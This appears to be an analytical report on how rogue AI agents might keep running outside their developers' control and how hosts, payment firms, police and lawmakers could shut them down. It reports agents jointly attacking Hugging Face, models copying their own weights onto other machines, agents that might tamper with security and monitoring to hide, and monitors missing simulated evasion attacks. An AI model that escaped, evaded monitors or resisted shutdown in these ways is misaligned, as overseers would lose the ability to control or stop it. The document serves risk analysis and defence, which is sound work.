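Sanctions on an exchange can take years to have much effect. The United States sanctioned Garantex, which operated mainly from Russia, in April 2022, but it kept trading for almost three years. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers. Tether, the company behind the largest stablecoin, froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets, and the exchange suspended its services. In August, the US sanctioned a successor, which it said Garantex employees had created and which had taken over customers' funds. Bulletproof hosts such as Aeza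 responded to sanctions in much the same way.

The freeze itself worked at once, which matters for agents with wallets. Qu and colleagues write that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the underlying network. That is true, but the company that issues a stablecoin can block the tokens inside the wallet. Circle, which issues USDC, has this power, and USDC appears to be the cryptocurrency agents use most. Hodge found that it made up 99.6% of the value paid through x402. Some other cryptocurrencies have no issuer that can block them.

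To seize an agent's money, investigators must first work out which wallet belongs to it. Hodge thinks this will require monitoring the number of payments, because the individual sums are too small to attract attention. If investigators did find the wallet, they would not need to find a person as well, just as the FBI seized Qakbot's cryptocurrency without announcing any arrests. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should allow the authorities to freeze or seize a self-sovereign agent's funds directly. This would not switch off a server the agent had paid for in advance, but the agent would have to find more money before the lease ran out.

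## Could a botnet run a capable AI model?

An agent that ran on other people's devices would not have to pay for hosting. Botnet operators have used such devices for decades, and the best-known forecast about rogue agents is that they may soon be able to build their own botnet. But most botnets consist of ordinary household and office devices, which usually have far less memory than a capable language model needs.

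### Amodei's forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) warned that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and thought it would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

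Amodei worries about this for two reasons. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. Some later evidence fits this. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, and the new score was higher than expected from the earlier trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that this is only one data point.

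The other reason is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. The warning therefore depends on developers making their agents more capable without making them much better aligned.

The attack is stronger evidence that the agents were willing to break rules together than that they could keep control of machines. They had access to a few dozen of Hugging Face's servers for two days, and their models never left OpenAI's hardware. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that the industry should slow down, but he did not mention a botnet in the reply that Franzen quotes.

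### What would a takeover mean?

Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be expensive and nearly impossible, even for AI agents, because it runs on so many networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He complained that people can invent any number of such plots if they don't have to show how each step would happen.

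If "the entire internet" means every machine on it, the critics are almost certainly right. The four botnets that authorities acted against in March 2026 together had more than three million devices, less than one in a thousand of the billions online.

But an attacker could do enormous damage with much less. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted banks, hospitals and government offices worldwide, as Ortutay recalls. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti said that thousands of agents could cause serious disruption even if their decisions were merely good enough.

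Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would also be less than the trillions that human criminals already cost the world each year, by Oliver Sourbut's estimate. It would not prove that anyone had taken over the internet, or that the agents responsible could keep running afterwards.

Conficker and Mozi stayed on victims' devices for years, but they were small programs that needed very little computing power. AI agents could last as long on such devices only if their model could also run there or kept running somewhere else.

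### How much memory does a model need?

Unlike ordinary malware, an AI swarm needs a model and the computing power to run it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute described this requirement to Sabin as a "leash". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely any time soon, because the best current models "require massive data centers just to run them".

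Simple arithmetic can test this objection. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all its weights in fast memory, and the space they take up is easy to calculate:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Qwen3.6-27B, one of the open-weight models that copied themselves in the tests by Air and colleagues, has 27 billion parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so its weights take up 54 gigabytes (GB). They fit on one A100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and leave 26 GB for the text the model is working on. A home router or security camera usually has less than 2 GB of memory, so the weights alone are more than 27 times what it can hold.

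Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. At two bytes each, the parameters would have needed 244 GB, more than the 160 GB of memory on the two chips that Air and colleagues used to run the model.

| Model | Two bytes per parameter | One byte | Half a byte |
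|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters (the smallest that copied itself in Pan's experiment) | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| 27 billion (Qwen3.6-27B) | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 122 billion (Qwen3.5-122B) | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| One trillion (an invented example) | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Even the smallest figure in the table, 7 GB, is more than three times the memory of a well-equipped router. Some models need less calculation than their size suggests, but not less memory. Qwen3.5-122B uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it produces, but the selection keeps changing, so all 122 billion have to stay in memory.

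Most of the devices in the March 2026 botnets were cameras, video recorders and routers. At best, they could have run an agent's scaffolding.

Personal computers come closer to being able to run a capable model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Few of the computers in botnets such as Emotet and Qakbot would have had such a card, which costs more than most home computers.

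Thickstun is therefore right about ordinary devices, but he exaggerates what a single copy of a leading model needs. Developers keep the sizes of their best closed models secret. If one had a trillion parameters, its weights would fit on 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each at two bytes per parameter, or on 13 chips at one byte. A few servers can hold that many chips. AI companies need massive data centres because they train new models and serve millions of customers at once.

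Thickstun also said the fear would seem more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. By the time his comments appeared in September, both Palisade and the Toronto-led team had published experiments in which models did so, though the researchers had supplied target machines that had suitable processors.

### Where are the machines that could run one?

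Only a small share of the world's computing infrastructure could host the leading models, as Thickstun says, but the absolute amount is large and growing quickly. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

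About 1,200 agents joined the message board at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Even if the new chips could run only ten million agents, running that many would take about one part in 8,000 of their capacity. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Most of these chips are in data centres, where an intruder would find it harder to hide than on a home router, whose owner is unlikely to notice some extra traffic. A company that paid tens of thousands of dollars for a chip wants to use it, so it has more reason to investigate when somebody else's model is taking up the chip's memory. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors, though they expect that fraction to grow.

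The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Thickstun described a nightmare in which people keep shutting a model down and it reappears in Russia, where they can't reach it. But Russia shares the remaining 18% or so with every other country, so a model would have fewer places to run there than ordinary malware does.

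Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, thinks an AI system could obtain this hardware. He told Ortutay that a system that bends the rules might contact a cloud company and find a way to run on its machines. The original developer could not then switch it off. Either the system would pay for the service, or the people paying would not know it was there. From there, he said, it could break into more hardware or find ways to get money.

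Aguirre is right that the developer would lose control, but the cloud company could still switch off the machine, and so could whoever was paying for it if they looked at what it was doing. His conclusion that there would be "no one to turn you off" goes too far.

The agents would also have to keep paying for the chips. Air and colleagues put the price of renting one A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $730 to $1,460 a month. That is five to ten times the $146 that the bulletproof host MaxiDed typically charged for a physical server on which it allowed abuse. The two more powerful chips for Qwen3.5-122B would cost $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $3,650 to $5,840 a month. These sums are small for a ransomware group, but the agents in the 2026 business tests did not earn enough to cover them.

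### Will smaller models remove the obstacle?

The hardware objection weakens as small models improve. In tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself at least as often as Qwen3.5-122B, an earlier model with more than four times as many parameters. The researchers expect each generation of models to be able to self-replicate on cheaper hardware, and think containment will become much harder once models can do so on consumer machines.

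When size isn't limited, open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability in the first part of 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Open-weight models are further behind closed models in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that gap stayed the same and closed models reached the level Amodei fears sometime between March and September 2027, open-weight models would reach it between about September 2027 and April 2028.

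GLM-5.3 can already do serious damage. In an offline test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it worked without human help and produced successful attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, though they think a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

However, the best open-weight models do not fit on a gaming card. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, is too large for a card with 32 GB of memory. In a conference talk described by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker predicts that a model with the same ability will fit on such a card within roughly 18 months, and considers this estimate conservative. The speaker also expects models that run on personal hardware to keep trailing the leading ones, but by less. Even if these predictions are right, owners would have to replace most cameras and routers before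 a botnet of such devices could run the model.

Falling prices seem to point to a much faster change. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents.

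How fast costs fall depends heavily on what is measured. They fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. The decline was fastest when a level of performance was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

If memory requirements fell as quickly as prices, the equivalent of a 54 GB model would need about 4 GB after one year and a third of a gigabyte after two, an amount many routers have. But prices fall not only when models get smaller, but also when chips become faster or a company serves more customers with each chip. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, and a reader commenting on their article adds that companies may be selling at a loss.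 These other factors make a model cheaper to use through its developer's servers without making it fit on a smaller device.

The benchmarks also cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. Breaking into a machine, setting up a model and keeping it running is longer and messier work, so its cost may fall more slowly. The ability an agent needs could also rise, because defenders will have better models by the time a gaming card can run one as good as today's best. However, Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software.

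### What would the botnet depend on?

For at least the next few years, a large botnet of household devices could probably run only the scaffolding of a capable agent. The model would have to run elsewhere, and how easily people could stop it would depend on whether it was hosted or open-weight.

If the botnet relied on a model hosted by its developer, the developer could stop even millions of devices at once by refusing their requests, without having to find or clean any of them. It would first have to distinguish these requests from those of ordinary customers, which could be slow if the agents used many stolen accounts.

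No company can switch off an open-weight model for everybody, but the model still has to run on a machine with enough memory. In the main experiments with the Toronto-led team's worm, copies on small devices sent their requests to models on a few shared machines. Switching off those machines would have left the copies unable to plan another attack. The shared machines had much the same role as a botnet's command servers, and TrickBot's recovery suggests that defenders would have to find nearly all such machines, since a few missed ones might keep the agents running.

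A copy that includes its own model is harder to deal with. Once one of the copies made by Air and colleagues was running, it needed nothing from the machine it came from or from any AI company. Defenders would have to shut down each copy separately, but each would also need at least one data-centre chip or an expensive graphics card. This would limit them to far fewer copies than a large botnet has devices.

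A rogue agent that started on a leading closed model would have to either steal the model's weights and find several powerful chips to run them on, or switch to an open-weight model that is some months behind.

### A rogue deployment inside an AI company

An agent that stayed at the company that developed it would have neither problem, because the weights and chips are already there. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Platformer, forecasts that agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden deployment inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027.

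Agents that can do this won't necessarily try. Cotra saw more cooperation, deception and ambition in the Hugging Face attack than in the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She thinks agents might try very hard if these traits increased by as much again, and she writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that there may not be another warning before it is too late.

Computing power would not be an obstacle to such a deployment. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a single test in July, so a few hundred more might not have stood out. Those extra agents could also have directed a botnet from OpenAI's computers, using the infected devices only to carry out instructions. Amodei's forecast would then not depend on fitting a capable model into a router's memory.

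But the company would still own the machines and could turn them off, as OpenAI did within about three days of connecting its agents to the attack. Cotra worries that agents would tamper with the company's security and monitoring so that nobody knew there was anything to turn off. A deployment hidden this way could last a long time, but the company could still shut it down if it found it, unless the agents had also copied their weights to outside machines. Air and colleagues count copying the weights out, and the extra hardware a leading model may need, as barriers that a person releasing an open-weight worm would not face.

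## What could shut down an agent that had left its developer's machines?

OpenAI was able to end its agents' activity in July 2026 because their models were still running on OpenAI's computers. If an agent had set up a model on someone else's machine, OpenAI could not have switched that model off. Stopping it would have been up to the machine's owner, the operators of the networks that connected it to the internet, the firms that handled its payments, and the police.

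### Who could act

Nobody has yet had to remove a rogue agent from machines its developer doesn't control, so most of the precedents in the table come from cases against criminals. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Who acts | What they can stop | Precedent | Likely speed | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every agent that uses its servers | OpenAI shut down a family of research models in July 2026 | Minutes for one account, about three days for the models | Small for one account, large for a popular model |
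| Cloud or hosting company | Copies on its own machines | Legitimate companies cut off some of MaxiDed's servers early | Minutes to days after a convincing complaint | Small if nobody else uses the machine |
| Upstream provider | All traffic to and from a network | McColo lost its main connections in one day in 2008 | Minutes after a decision that may take months | Large if the network has honest customers |
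| Address registry | The registration of an address block, but not the machine | Registries exposed an impostor in 2025, and its provider disconnected it | Days or longer | Large if other people use the block |
| Domain registry | A domain name, but not the machine | The FBI took over Virtualine's domain in October 2026 | Quick once a court has approved it | Small if only the agent uses the name |
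| Payment company | Future payments | Tether froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets in 2025 | Immediate, but a server stays on until its lease ends | Customers may lose access to their money |
| Police and courts | Machines, names and money within their jurisdiction | Police removed Emotet from its victims' computers in 2021 | Usually months or years of preparation | Small for a precise seizure |

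Most of these actions are quick, but finding the agent, working out whom to call and persuading them to act takes longer. The networks carrying the false NTT routes, for instance, had not answered Spamhaus after three weeks.

Actions that can shut down more machines are usually less precise. A hosting company can switch off a single server, but somebody has to tell it which one. An upstream provider needs to know only which network the server is on, but disconnecting it cuts off every customer on that network.

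*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible responses in order of escalation. The first is monitoring by the developer, followed by revoking the agent's logins and shutting down the model. If those fail, the data centre's operator can shut down the facility, the authorities can try to force networks to disconnect it, and the last resort is to cut off its electricity. Later steps tend to affect more people who have nothing to do with the agent.

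Companies that use agents can already buy tools for the lower steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that can halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account, and then block the logins the agent needs. It is useful against an agent inside the customer's own systems, but it has no control over someone else's server.

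### If the agent has its own weights

If an agent has its own copy of the weights, its developer can't stop it, but the other actions in the table still work. A host can switch off the server, a provider can disconnect it, the police can seize it, and a payment company can block next month's rent. Taking over a domain name would do less, because the model would keep running.

Most of these measures have to be repeated for every copy of the agent. Air and colleagues write that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, because every copy must be disabled. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding and switching off each copy within a month. If there are 100 copies and the searches are independent, the chance of switching them all off within that month is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

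In practice, the chances of finding different copies of an agent would be linked. One set of payment records could reveal dozens of rented servers at once, while a host that refused to cooperate could protect all the copies on its machines. Police have used records in this way before, when a seized database led them to customers of the Smokeloader botnet.

### No operator to arrest

Arrests can help end a criminal service, as they did with the advertising fraud 3ve, because someone in prison usually can't rebuild it. But if nobody is operating the agent, the police have nobody to arrest. Switching off one copy doesn't eliminate its skills either, since every other copy has the same weights.

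The threat of prison also makes some criminals give up before they are caught, or cooperate afterwards, but nothing comparable is known to work on an AI system.

Colgan and colleagues note that when a person misuses an AI system, or when the system breaks down, the authorities can order its owner to act. But a system outside human control may not have an owner who can stop it.

The police might still be able to arrest people, such as the owner of a hosting service that knowingly sheltered the agent. They also don't always need a suspect, since a court can order the seizure of a server regardless of who or what is using it.

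If the agent ran on an open-weight model, investigators could also download the same model and study how it behaves, which they can't do with a human criminal. They would still lack the agent's instructions and notes, which could matter as much as the weights.

### Cutting off the electricity

Colgan and colleagues, most of them political scientists, examined whether American officials could stop an escaped AI system by cutting power to a data centre, which politicians and journalists often imagine as the last resort. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could currently do so quickly within the law.

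They think cutting the power would be most useful when the system is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware that investigators have identified. In a much graver emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In a moderate case, if the companies involved refused to act, going through the courts would be the realistic way to force a shutdown, and disconnecting the building from the grid would be a weak backup.

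Cutting the power might not stop the agent, because data centres are built to survive power cuts. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many more sites could host an escaped copy. These sites are also smaller and harder to spot than the ones that train leading models.

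The analysis covers only American authority over American facilities. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can set itself up elsewhere before officials detect it and issue an order. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to carry out that decision.

### Shutting down the internet

More drastic measures would not depend on finding each copy. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, considers three that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. It assumes an extreme case in which the AI system has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and poses an imminent threat to humanity or the US government.

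The first measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. Ordinary building materials would weaken the pulse, and nobody could know how well the measure worked without trying it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate, and the pulses could disable the power grids that people would need to fight back.

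Shutting down the global internet would be less violent but probably impossible to do completely. The internet has more than 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 undersea cables, counting those still planned, as well as satellites and private links. The United States would need the cooperation of many companies and governments abroad. A partial shutdown could slow the spread of an AI system, but it would disrupt banking, emergency services and the control systems of factories and utilities.

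Even a complete shutdown of the internet would leave every copy running on its own machine. People would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the system with other software. One kind would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power, and another would find and delete the system's copies. Vermeer considers this relatively more likely to work than the other two options, partly because the second kind could use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to use whatever computing power it could find. But no such tool exists, and people could lose control of it too, because the independence it would need to win might be incompatible with keeping it under control.

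Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has spread worldwide, so preventing that spread is vital. This is much bleaker than the record of botnet takedowns would suggest, mainly because Vermeer assumes a far more capable opponent. None of these measures would make sense against a few hundred copies on rented servers. Vermeer notes that where investigators can identify specific targets, other responses, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, would probably do less damage.

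### Deciding that it is an emergency

Before anyone could order a shutdown, officials would have to agree on what they were dealing with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants played senior American officials advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or somebody else.

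Many of them thought the United States could not respond adequately with its current capabilities. If the attacker was a rogue agent, they thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, because in the scenario it had already spread so widely. They were judging one invented scenario, but identifying the attacker is also difficult in real incidents. Four months passed before outsiders publicly linked the RubyGems packages to OpenAI's agents.

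Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that companies' safety frameworks also lack a clear threshold for when an incident becomes an emergency. They recommend that developers set up and practise procedures for raising the alarm, and that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory.

The US government can act quickly against a model that is still on its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic can't check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The department did not publish its legal basis. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security,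 it probably used export controls, which let it impose a licence requirement immediately by letter.

The order is the clearest example so far of the harm to bystanders, because ordinary customers lost access along with the people the government wanted to exclude. It had nothing to do with a rogue agent, though, and would not have affected a copy running elsewhere. Alan Rozenshtein, writing about the case in Lawfare, objects that the government has enormous power over advanced models but no coherent rules for when to use it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, raises the same concern about newer proposals, which leave unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

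### New powers over developers and data centres

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, suspend accounts and cut off users. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

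The bill would cover some hosts, but not those most relevant to an escaped agent. It applies to companies that operate an advanced model, offer it to others as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A big cloud company that sells access to such models could qualify, but a firm that only rents out servers would not. The model must also have been developed with more than $100 million of computing power, which almost certainly excludes the smaller open-weight models that copied themselves in the tests by Air and colleagues.

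The definition of an incident includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but it leaves another gap by excluding anything that happens during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the power did not apply. The text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI's staff connected their agents to the attack, so its drafters could not have had that case in mind.

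A related bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The kill switch bill would allow them 15 days. Either bill would have given the government an account of the Hugging Face attack, but neither deadline is short enough to help stop an agent that is spreading.

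A proposed amendment to a British cybersecurity bill would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in it, during an emergency. Alex Sobel, the Labour member of parliament behind the amendment, told the House of Commons in June that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). The text, which the campaign group ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, doesn't limit the power to a model's developer, so it could apply to an open-weight model on a rented server. Computer Weekly reports that the power is meant for catastrophic risks to people's lives, essential services or national security.

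The Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net". Critics replied that Britain would still depend on foreign technology, according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports the argument that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligent systems built in the United States. That is a reasonable objection to relying on the switch against every danger from AI, but it is weaker for a rogue copy in a British data centre, which British authorities would be best placed to shut down.

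Other critics think that a kill switch could itself be dangerous. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that the American bill would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s, encrypted telephone calls but had a built-in way for the authorities to listen. The worry about any such mechanism is that someone else might learn to use it.

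A shutdown triggered by a false alarm could also do harm. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. The American bill partly addresses this by directing the Secretary to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure.

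### Identifying customers and controlling chips

Another approach is to make it harder to rent computing power anonymously. Many cloud companies mainly check that a new customer can pay. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, partly to prevent cyberattacks. Governments could also require an agent that opens an account or makes large payments to be registered to a person or company.

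Identity records would help after an escape too, because a host could tell investigators who had rented a server and what else that customer was renting. The records could also make shutdowns more precise. Anthropic had to cut off everybody in June because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

Identity checks reduce every honest customer's privacy. To find out which customers are foreign, a company has to ask all of them, and it then holds identity documents that thieves may want. People with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and journalists' sources, might lose access to services they rely on.

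The rules would also have to cover resellers, such as the merchants who rented servers for the bulletproof host MaxiDed. Identifying customers would not stop an agent from using machines it had broken into, since their owners would already have passed any checks.

Controls built into the chips would not depend on honest hosts. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for New American Security, a think tank in Washington, for AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. An authority could refuse to renew the licence for a chip that a rogue agent was using, wherever the chip was. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need to be much harder to tamper with, and every country with access to such chips would need to coordinate. The comparison with the Clipper chip fits this proposal better than the American bill, because anyone who gained control of the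 licences could switch off other people's computers. Licensed chips would also take years to replace those already in use.

### Stopping an agent before it leaves

The same takedown methods can succeed or fail depending on how soon they begin, because the agent can keep copying itself while people decide what to do. Suppose a copy takes ten days on average to produce another. If defenders switch off each copy after five days on average, it produces about half a successor, and the copies die out. If they take 20 days, each copy produces about two, and after ten generations there are about a thousand copies for every one at the start (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

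Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will usually emerge gradually, which would give people time to intervene if they noticed the early signs. The Hugging Face attack supports both views, since OpenAI had weeks of warning signs and did not act on them.

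OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to read its agents' reasoning and alert staff to apparently dangerous behaviour, according to Axios. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July, the alert that led staff to the agents came eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face.

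The pause rule may matter more than the earlier alert, because in June staff noticed suspicious activity and let it continue. Under the new rule they would have to justify letting it continue, though they could still mistake a real danger for a false alarm.

Monitors also miss some attacks. Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks designed to evade detection, running each one ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in every trial, 12 in some trials and 20 in none. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed only some of them.

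Since monitoring is unreliable, it helps to restrict what an agent can do if nobody is watching. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting where companies use an AI system, which tools it has and what it may do. Anthropic's incidents, for example, depended on internet access that the models were not meant to have.

Protecting the weights is the most valuable precaution for a closed model, because the developer can shut down every running copy as long as nobody else has the weights. Their size makes them easier to protect, because large files take longer to copy. If a server could send out no more than 5 gigabytes a day, copying a 1,000-gigabyte model from it would take 200 days. Such a limit need not disrupt the service, because servers that answer customers mostly send text, which takes up little space.

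A developer can't add these precautions to an open-weight model after release, because it can't recall the copies. Its only chance to prevent escape is when it decides whether to publish the weights. After that, stopping an agent depends on hosts, networks and police.

### Replication in company safety rules

AI companies once treated self-replication as a reason to tighten their safeguards. Anthropic's original safety policy listed it among the abilities that would require a stricter set of protections, known as ASL-3. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. Under the checkpoint, a model with this ability would get further evaluation but not automatically the stricter protections.

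OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, moving replication from the categories it tracks, which can delay a model's release, to a list of research subjects. OpenAI said the list was for dangers that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which include being plausible, severe and measurable.

Anthropic's decision may have made little difference to its strongest models, because it had kept them under ASL-3 protections since May 2025 over concerns about biological weapons. Still, a threshold for replication would require the company to keep measuring its models' ability to replicate and to respond when that ability rose.

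The case for leaving replication off these lists has weakened since the companies made their changes. The experiments that Air and colleagues published in May 2026 make it hard to argue that the ability is implausible or that nobody can measure it. It is less certain that the ability could cause severe harm, because the test conditions favoured the agents.

The Hugging Face attack came later still. The changes Axios describes at OpenAI since then concern monitoring and emergency shutdown, not the list of abilities that can delay a release. They should help the company stop agents on its own servers, but they don't determine what it must do before releasing a model that could keep itself running elsewhere.
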